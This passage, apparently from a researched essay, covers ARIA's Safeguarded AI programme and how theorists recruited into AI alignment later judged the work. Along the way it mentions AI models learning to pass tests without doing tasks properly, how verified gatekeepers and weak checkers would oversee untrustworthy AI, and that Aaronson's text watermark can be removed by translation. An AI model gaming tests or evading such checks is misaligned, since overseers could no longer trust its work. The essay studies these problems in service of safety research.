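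ARIA also wanted to change how theorists worked together. Twice a year, everyone in the programme would fill in a confidential survey about the others, to help ARIA estimate each team's Shapley value, which is its share of the credit based on how much it adds to every possible group of teams. If two results are useless separately and worth £10 million together, each gets credit for £5 million. Ordinary academic careers give mathematicians little reason to adjust a definition so that somebody else can use it, and ARIA meant the survey to give them one.

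The thesis listed problems for theorists to start on. One was to relate several languages mathematicians use to draw systems as diagrams, including those of Fabio Zanasi, Amar Hadzihasanovic, David Jaz Myers and Jade Master. Dalrymple's model was Peter Landin's 1966 paper "The Next 700 Programming Languages", which described a common core that many languages could share. All four researchers later led projects in the programme. A recruiter who can discuss mathematicians' own papers has less need for comparisons to Turing.

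Another problem was how to represent three kinds of uncertainty. A program may toss a coin, make a choice whose odds nobody knows, or never finish. A set of probability distributions whose totals may fall short of 1 can represent all three. For example, the set might include every chance of heads from 40% to 60%, with up to 5% missing in case the coin never lands. Dalrymple noted that computer scientists had found a structure of this kind while studying programs, and that Kosoy and Appel had independently found much the same one while working on AI safety. Similar agreement made the definitions of computation trustworthy, though this example is small and concerns uncertainty, not agency.

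### Who came

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, more than the call had planned for. The table sorts them by main subject, as inferred from titles and, where available, descriptions. Several could go in more than one row.

| Main subject | Projects | Project leads |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 10 | Zanasi, Corfield, Myers, Bonchi, Capucci, Master and Mihejevs, Staton, Hadzihasanovic, Sobocinski, Gambino |
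| Meaning, types and logic of programs | 6 | Kammar, Yoshida, Silva, Kavvos, Komendantskaya and Atkey, Rajani and Orchard |
| Verification and certificates | 4 | Abate, Calinescu, Giacobbe, Gogioso |
| Learning theory | 1 | Kosoy |
| Computational mechanics | 1 | Rosas |

Category theory and the theory of programming languages account for 16 of the 22 grants. Their share of the money may differ, since ARIA doesn't list the size of each grant. This outcome was likely because most of the themes welcomed in the call came from these two fields, though it also invited other approaches. Many mathematicians, such as number theorists and geometers, would have found little in the call that matched their training.

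The programme attracted established academics. People at universities, including professors at Oxford and University College London, led or jointly led 16 of the projects, and they could take part without giving up their posts. By contrast, none of the recruits MIRI named during its 2018 drive had come from a university post in mathematics or theoretical computer science. ARIA's success may be due as much to good funding and familiar problems as to its argument about AI.

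John Baez, who had attended MIRI's workshop in December 2013, wrote in *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) that applied category theorists were flocking to AI "because that's where the money is". He stayed out of it himself because he instinctively dislikes hot topics and thought that AI was mainly making rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. But many of the people joining were his friends, and he was glad that Britain was funding safeguarded AI and not just AI. He thought that involving good mathematicians should improve the safeguarded work's chances, though he was pessimistic about AI safety in general because companies were racing ahead.

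Baez also told a cautionary tale about Symbolica, a company George Morgan founded after leaving Tesla. An investor put in another $30 million after researchers steered the company towards category theory. In April 2024, a post on the n-Category Café (2024), the group blog where Baez writes, shared adverts for six jobs there. Its author noted that some category theorists were worried about hype, but was more worried about what would happen if the technology worked. By Baez's later account, Morgan never fully believed in the approach, disagreed with the category theorists he had hired, and fired some of them.

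In the comments, the mathematician Tom Leinster asked David Corfield, one of the grant holders, what ARIA was like. Leinster was suspicious of its management jargon and its apparent links to the military and intelligence services. Corfield answered that it had mostly been "great fun" to discuss ideas with so many people who thought in terms of category theory. He said he had learned a lot and still had time to study the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of how people reason. He called the programme's goal very ambitious and worthy, and said he had seen nothing to make him suspicious. He had been in the programme for less than a year, and he didn't say whether he expected its method to work.

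### Can anyone write the model or the specification?

Dalrymple organised the programme around three possible objections: that nobody can specify real-world safety formally, that AI systems trained to meet such a specification wouldn't be competitive, and that nobody would use them. To answer them, he proposed three sensible tests, which were still only plans in 2024. Non-mathematicians would write models and specifications with the new tools, a certified controller would outperform uncertified ones in simulation, and an organisation would put a system of this kind into regular use.

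The first objection is the most serious. Early AI researchers tried to write down knowledge about the world by hand. Dalrymple quoted the essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that this fails because the world is endlessly complex, and that researchers should instead build methods that can discover this complexity. Dalrymple therefore asked his theorists only for a language for writing models. AI systems would draft most of the models from scientific papers, spreadsheets and measurements, and human experts would check them.

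This makes the writing easier, but the checking still has to be done. In the grid example, if the load moves towards the limit with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3, the chance of ever overloading is about 1.7%, nearly eighteen times what the certificate allows, even though every step of the proof is correct. Soares's 2015 example of a circuit that became a radio is even harder to guard against, because an expert would have to notice that the model left out radio waves. A capable AI system that searches for the best plan the model permits may well find such gaps.

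Dalrymple's partial answer is to compare the model with incoming data while the system runs, and to switch to the backup if they disagree. That should catch gradual changes, such as a load that drifts upwards more often than expected. It's less useful against harms that the sensors don't measure or that happen all at once.

Dalrymple also limited the first applications to problems that scientists already understand in principle, that are reasonably predictable, and that are difficult mostly because they have many interacting parts, such as balancing a power grid or planning deliveries. This is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves out the systems that alignment researchers worry about most, such as one that can persuade people or invent new technology. He believed that people would eventually be able to model all the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends.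 Similarly, the most ambitious goal in ARIA's call was a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A certified grid controller would show that the method works on grids, but it would be only weak evidence that the method could work on that scale.

Dalrymple didn't expect one engineer to decide what counts as acceptable harm in a specification. He wanted the people affected to deliberate together and revise the specification as they learned, and he set aside part of the programme for social scientists to work out how. He also asked for something much narrower than a definition of human values. Most people can agree on what an injury is, and a limit on injuries is useful even if nobody can define a good life. But a system can meet such a specification and still do harm that nobody thought to list.

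### The pivot

ARIA planned to spend £18 million on the machine learning part of the programme and to choose one non-profit organisation to train AI systems that could write models, search for proofs and act as certified controllers. Dalrymple cancelled this part and explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025.

Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's help. He told colleagues he would probably reject every applicant for the main grant, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't just stop the competition. Dalrymple hadn't realised he could do that so close to the deadline. Up to five teams had already received money to spend three and a half months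 preparing full proposals, so the decision was hard on them, but finishing the competition would have wasted more of everyone's time.

Ammann was the programme director by May 2026, when she set out the new plan in a second thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reported that the £18 million had gone to the tools for modelling and proof. Another reason she gave for the change was that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI and is due to end in late 2027.

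In the new plan, large numbers of AI agents write software and other designs, along with proofs that these are correct. Ammann argued that AI can now produce code far faster than anyone can check it. She cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs, which would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The plan puts cybersecurity first because the need is urgent and software is easier to model than the physical world. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the public internet.

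Ammann repeated the comparison to Codd, adding that the heaviest users of the new language would be AI agents. But her best precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers used software with mathematical proofs of correctness, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter that carried people. HACMS is a recent success with the method ARIA wants to use, on the kind of software it wants to protect, though it isn't the kind of example Dewey had looked for in 2017, because the software wasn't an AI system. The main obstacle was that proofs took too much work for larger programs, and AI may well remove it.

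The new plan is more achievable but has less to do with alignment as originally conceived. The gatekeeper was supposed to control what a powerful AI system does. Secure software limits the damage that such a system, or a person using one, can do by breaking into computers, but it doesn't change the system's goals. Ammann acknowledged that the programme still relies to some extent on AI agents behaving well, and listed as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

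### What happened to the theory teams

In November 2025, about 60 people from the programme met in Edinburgh. Baez (2025) wrote in a social media post that Myers was originally supposed to combine the work of many teams, a huge job, but that all but a few teams had recently been "cut off from the main project" and could do whatever they wanted. In the remaining project, Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would probably build software for programming with category theory, Myers would continue his general theory of how to assemble systems from smaller ones, and Master would build an example using Petri nets.

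A Petri net describes a system as tokens that move between places according to fixed rules. In a simple epidemic, one rule takes a token from "healthy" and one from "infected" and puts two in "infected", while another moves a token from "infected" to "recovered". Someone who models hospitals separately can join the two nets at "infected". Myers and a colleague, Sophie Libkind, were due to produce a 300-page document by September 2026 explaining how the whole system works.

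ARIA had announced in the original call that it would explore many ideas in the first year and concentrate on a single solution in the second, so the narrowing need not have been a response to faster AI. The first grants ran until September 2025, and existing teams had to apply again for the next year's money. Baez's account is consistent with that plan.

It is less clear who kept their funding. Baez's remark that the other teams could do what they liked might mean that they still had money to spend or that their grants were over. ARIA still lists all 22 projects, without dates or amounts. In August 2026 it moved the programme's research area into a larger one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a note on Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, this affected no active funding, but that wouldn't cover a team whose grant had already ended. Taking a one-year grant that may lead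 nowhere is riskier for an independent researcher than for an academic with a permanent post.

### Recruiting theorists when AI can prove theorems

Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning work because he didn't want to pay for something that AI companies would soon supply. The same reasoning could apply to theorists. Ammann's plan already leaves the hard work of proof search to AI, with a small, trusted program to check the results. If AI systems become good enough at finding proofs, it will be harder to justify paying someone a year's salary to prove routine results about a new modelling language.

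But a checked proof shows only that a statement follows from the definitions. Suppose you ask for a program that sorts lists, and specify only that its output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This mistake is obvious, but a similar one in a model of an entire power grid might not be. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to check these especially carefully.

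That strengthens the case for theorists who are good at choosing definitions, a skill that Wentworth considered rare and Cotton-Barratt thought Open Philanthropy's reviewers had undervalued. There is less reason to select people by the theorems they have proved, as Kosoy's fellowship does. Past proofs are still some evidence of good judgement, since mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong by trying to prove things with it, and a beginner who leaves all the proofs to AI may never develop that judgement.

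A good AI assistant might also let a theorist explore the consequences of a definition in days instead of months, so ARIA might need fewer theorists for the same work. But faster work wouldn't remove every delay. Quicker proofs about the wrong kind of code might not have brought coding theorists to Shannon's limit any sooner.

Dalrymple also wants AI companies to train their models with ARIA's tools. Models sometimes learn to pass tests without doing the task properly, which is much harder when they have to prove that a program works in every case. He called the arrangement a win for both sides, because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. Soares had kept MIRI's results private partly because he feared they would help people build more powerful AI. Dalrymple is counting on more capable models, so the theorists he recruited may speed up the AI progress that made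 him change his plans.

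## What recruited theorists said afterwards

Corfield commented on ARIA early in his grant. Other theorists have described alignment research after several years of doing it, so their accounts can be used to test the founding-theory comparison. It counts against the pitch if people gave up because a promised theory never arrived, but not if they left over secrecy or money, which can make people leave any job.

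### A complete theory before AGI

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) recalled that in 2015, after finishing a master's degree at Stanford, she turned down a higher-paid machine learning job at Google to join MIRI. She did so because she thought alignment was more important, and because MIRI's researchers took seriously some ideas she had reached on her own, such as treating Solomonoff induction as a formal account of learning from evidence. She doesn't say that anyone cited Shannon, and she mentions Turing only as someone her colleagues would probably have counted as an important philosopher.

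The group she joined did expect to produce a founding theory. She described its task as creating "an integrated, formal theory" of values, decisions, knowledge and self-improvement before the rest of the world built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. MIRI's leaders thought AGI was probably less than 20 years away.

Taylor counted logical induction and reflective oracles among her best research. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, which seems to invite the kind of contradiction that Turing exploited. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, making both "yes" and "no" wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability. The program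 then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the rules allow either answer. Theorists can use such an oracle to describe agents that reason about others as powerful as themselves, which AIXI can't do. No computer can run a reflective oracle in full, so this is another solution in principle.

Taylor's difficulties began in 2017, when several people around MIRI came to expect AGI much sooner. By her account, MIRI then became very secretive, well over a year before Soares announced the policy to recruits. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, and an executive would connect people with similar projects. Colleagues also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, saying that discussing it could bring the danger closer. That October she had a psychotic break and spent time in hospital.

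In a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor gave MIRI's secrecy as one of several causes of her illness. She pointed out that the policy hid the information anyone would need to judge whether it was necessary. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed the influence of an associate outside MIRI, and she disputed this. Someone replying for her former employer accepted that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Outsiders can't determine what caused her illness, but the research conditions she described are consistent with what MIRI later told recruits.

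Taylor came closest to criticizing the pitch when she wrote about "rarity narratives", in which a few exceptional people have to do the essential work. Recruiters who cite Turing and Shannon rely on a similar idea. Taylor wrote that such stories can make a group insular and push its members to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. She had come to feel that solving alignment was uniquely her job. She didn't complain that the theory failed to appear.

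This is evidence, from one person in an unusually intense setting, that the claim can harm someone who believes it. She didn't want to abolish such stories, and cited the early quantum physicists as a small group that changed history. She recommended checking a supposed great thinker's public work against other sources to see where the ideas came from. She also wrote that she wasn't sad to have chosen MIRI over Google or a university.

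### A theorist who came after GPT-3

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, had heard Yudkowsky's appeals since about 2005 but kept away because he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do about a future AI system that nobody understood. In *OpenAI!* (2022), he announced that he was taking leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on the theory of AI safety. OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 had made the danger seem plausible to him and given theorists something to test their ideas on. He had told readers of his blog that he would need a technical question someone might be able to answer, and Jan Leike of OpenAI saw this and wrote to him.

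Aaronson made his own comparison with the early days of other fields. He thought Paul Christiano, his former student, had laid the foundations for "a meaty mathematical theory", but that it was still as primitive as the web or quantum computing theory in 1992. That could suggest rapid progress, since Peter Shor found his quantum method for factoring numbers in 1994. But Aaronson also wrote that he didn't know what his field could contribute, and his stated hopes were modest. He wanted to learn some new things and write some papers.

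OpenAI's alignment team had more specific hopes and was especially interested in theorems such as IP = PSPACE, which shows that a weak checker can verify a powerful but untrustworthy expert's answers to some extremely hard problems by asking the right questions. A simple example involves a colour-blind person and a friend who claims that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them alone, and asks the friend which happened. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

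Researchers hoped that people could question a very capable AI system in a similar way. But Aaronson explained in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) that such theorems start from a precise mathematical claim, and nobody knows how to turn "this AI will be nice" into one. He wondered whether doing so was 90% of the problem.

In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* (2025), Aaronson relayed a broader argument from Ilya Sutskever, who also recruited him. Sutskever argued that seeing something work isn't enough in safety research, so proofs matter even when they lag far behind what researchers believe. Like Soares's case for putting theory first, this doesn't show that anyone can find the theory. Aaronson's own precedent was modern cryptography, whose foundations theoretical computer scientists built. The comparison is good because cryptographers also need guarantees against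 a clever adversary, but unlike alignment researchers, they can usually define what the adversary must not be able to do. Aaronson claimed only that the precedent made alignment worth investigating.

His best-known result from OpenAI is a watermark for text. Suppose a language model considers two next words equally likely. The program uses a secret key to give each word a number between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the higher number. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, so each word is still picked half the time and the writing is no worse. But the numbers of the picked words average 2/3, while those of words chosen without the key average 1/2. Over 300 such choices, that difference is about ten times the normal random variation, so someone with the key can identify the text.

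The watermark is useful, but it is far from a theory of alignment. OpenAI never released it, partly because the company feared losing customers, though Google DeepMind uses something very similar. Aaronson acknowledged that a user can remove the watermark by asking for the text in French and translating it back, and that some colleagues cared more about superintelligence than about students cheating.

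He has also worked on a more foundational question of Christiano's, about a neural network with random settings that turns 20 yes-or-no inputs into ten numbers. There are about a million possible inputs, and each has roughly a 1-in-1,024 chance of making all ten numbers negative, so about a thousand of them should. It would be a remarkable coincidence if none did, and Christiano conjectured that there would then be evidence, short enough for someone to check, that the network isn't just random. If "all negative" stands for a disastrous action, such evidence would help people trust a network without testing every input.

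Aaronson doubts the conjecture, because a network might avoid the bad output for no reason that anyone could extract. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, haven't settled it, but they wrote a paper working out which kinds of random network the question makes sense for, since in some kinds nearly every input gives much the same output.

Seven years after her breakdown, Taylor was still looking for mathematics to do. She asked Aaronson which problems in theoretical computer science he thought were relevant to AI safety. He replied in a comment under his 2024 post *Openness on OpenAI* that problems of the form "formalize X" are "a dime a dozen", while precise conjectures that someone can set out to prove are much rarer.

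By October 2025 Aaronson described progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical" and said that, after a few years, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do. He nonetheless had a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, and was recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in Austin. He invited alignment researchers to bring his group their problems, as they would to a consultant. In 2024 he had called his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject "a huge mistake".

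### More puzzles than before

Wei Dai was disappointed with the theory itself. He proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and MIRI later developed a variant. Roughly, a UDT agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in, taking into account that agents who reason as it does will make the same choice. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track.

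One of the problems Dai listed involves the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a large population, 90% of the players use UDT and 10% always defect. The players meet in random pairs and can't tell which kind of player they are facing. If the UDT players all cooperate, they average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. If they all defect, they get 1, so they should cooperate. But the defectors then average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The agents with the supposedly better theory do worse, and Dai asked what that implies.

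Another problem is that people care about themselves in particular. Suppose someone knows that a machine will soon make two identical copies of her. Beforehand, she may want them to share her money, but afterwards each copy may want all of it. Her values have changed only because she learned which copy she is. UDT avoids this by assuming that the agent doesn't care about itself in particular, but people seem to.

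Dai listed seven problems, and as far as he knew nobody had definitively solved any of them. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. He had helped to create the theory and was not recruited to it, so his change of mind is weak evidence of how the pitch affected newcomers. It is better evidence that a mathematician who expected one founding theory to clear up the subject would have found more open questions than there were at the start.

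He also suggested that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present its version as a clear advance, and might have interested more academic philosophers by showing how puzzling the subject had become. MIRI's early workshop invitations had taken a similar approach with logicians.

Demski kept working on the older questions. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he was doing. He mainly studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties such as safety, the question behind the Löbian obstacle. He thinks the answer depends mainly on when one intelligence can trust another, including its own future self.

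*understanding trust project update* describes how Demski's model changed between two papers for Iliad's conferences. In the first, an agent could rewrite itself only through a special class of actions, whose effects it knew for certain. In the second, any action might disrupt its reasoning. The change matters because small risks accumulate. If each action has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent, the chance that it remains intact after 1,000 actions is about 37%. Demski called the second paper an incremental improvement.

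According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory because he wants to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. He now represents human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second. This uses MIRI's 2016 result, but only as part of another theory. He remains confident that the subject matters. In another description of his work for MATS, he says there are still fundamental unknowns in how to construct a safety argument. He also argues that experiments alone are a poor guide, because an intelligent agent can break a previously reliable pattern.

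### Useful to whom?

Altair recruits people to agent foundations, but in *My research agenda in agent foundations* he wrote that an additional person would do more good by helping to slow down AI. He does theory himself partly because he is comparatively good at it. He wants proofs that help people understand how systems behave, but doesn't expect them to make AGI provably safe. In his essay *Agent foundations*, he acknowledged that researchers were still working out which mathematical objects to study.

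*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, a forum username, and Kwa, 2023) is a dialogue about Kwa's year at MIRI. He worked there full time from September 2022 to March 2023, then about a quarter of the time until September. A commenter agreed that someone who hadn't found deconfusion very useful could sensibly turn to more concrete problems, but argued strongly for continuing to invest in it at this early stage. Both positions are reasonable, because deconfusion can take a long time to produce results, which also makes it hard for a researcher to tell slow progress from none.

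One participant in MATS's second programme changed his mind in the opposite direction. He left the programme believing that language models simulate the people whose writing they learned from, and that developers could therefore build safe superhuman assistants with a little extra training. He later decided that any system able to do original research must be able to pursue goals and get round obstacles. He blamed his earlier view on ideas fashionable at the time and on paying too much attention to the best current systems. His disappointment was with a hopeful view of existing AI, and it left him more sympathetic to the concerns behind agent foundations.

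Kosoy has worked on her agenda with money from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. MIRI funded her as a research associate, so she was not an employee and did not know about its secret internal research. She told Taylor she was very sorry about what had happened, but doubted Taylor's comparison of MIRI with Leverage Research, another ambitious Bay Area organisation, because she thought MIRI's leaders were probably acting in good faith.

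### The reasons compared

| Theorist | Expectation and its source | What changed | What came next | Evidence against the pitch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | A complete formal theory before AGI; MIRI | Secrecy and pressure | Left MIRI, still interested in theory | Partly: the belief that a few people must succeed added to the pressure |
| Aaronson | The beginnings of a mathematical theory; Christiano's work and OpenAI's recruiters | Nearly all progress came from experiments | Started a theory group in Austin | Weak: no theory yet, but he had promised himself little |
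| Dai | A better theory of decisions; his own research | Problems multiplied | Moved to metaphilosophy | No: nobody had recruited him with it |
| Demski | Less confusion about agency; his own reasoning | Wanted models closer to real AI development | Continues | No |
| Altair | Understanding through proofs; his own view of his strengths | No loss of faith reported | Runs Dovetail | No |
| Kwa | Not clear | Apparently found deconfusion less useful than hoped | Left after a year | Not clear |
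| MATS participant | Safe assistants from language models; ideas in circulation | Decided that research ability requires goals | Wrote a correction | No |
| Kosoy | A theory of aligned agents; her own agenda | No loss of faith reported | Continues | No |

The most common difficulty is that the work hasn't produced a usable theory. Aaronson and Dai both say so plainly, but neither accuses a recruiter of promising one. Kwa comes closest to finding the problems irrelevant, though this is only a commenter's impression.

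Deep learning persuaded Aaronson to join and led Demski to change what he was modelling. It also shortened Taylor's colleagues' estimates of the time left, which she thought had led to the secrecy. Only Taylor complained mainly about secrecy and working conditions.

Money plays a part in several accounts but does not explain anyone's disillusionment. Taylor accepted lower pay. Demski had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was asking donors to cover 2027. In 2025 Aaronson could pay for alignment research but worried about whether the American government would keep funding his quantum computing work.

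None of the eight clearly fits the pattern of joining because of Turing or Shannon and leaving because no comparable theory appeared. Taylor comes closest to the first part, since she joined a group that expected to create such a theory, but she said she chose it for the importance of the problem and the people she would work with.

### People who left without writing

Eight people are too few to show how common any of these views is. MIRI met five times as many outsiders at its introductory workshops in the summer of 2015 alone. The eight also chose to write, and people with a dramatic story or a continuing project have more reason to do so than someone who attended one workshop, lost interest and returned to their earlier research.

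Those who stayed often need money or recruits, which gives them a reason to sound hopeful, though they may still be entirely sincere. Demski was raising money, and Aaronson and Altair were recruiting. Employers can also discourage criticism. Aaronson told readers that, as far as he knew, he had signed nothing that would stop him from disparaging OpenAI. Taylor said little in public for about four years, largely because she was afraid, and wrote only after a former member of Leverage had described similar experiences. Other former recruits' silence therefore doesn't mean they were satisfied.

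These accounts also depend on memory, and a mathematician who was once excited by the comparison with Turing may later remember only the salary or the colleagues. The comparison may have discouraged other people from applying, and they have no reason to write a retrospective.

A programme could learn much more by asking everyone on arrival what they expect and why, then asking again a few years later. Counting alumni who still work on AI safety, as PIBBSS roughly does, doesn't show what they had expected or why others left. Most people would have to answer even a good questionnaire for the results to be reliable. If 20 out of 50 former participants replied and four of them said that a promised theory had never appeared, the true share could be from 8% to 68%, depending on how the other 30 would have answered.
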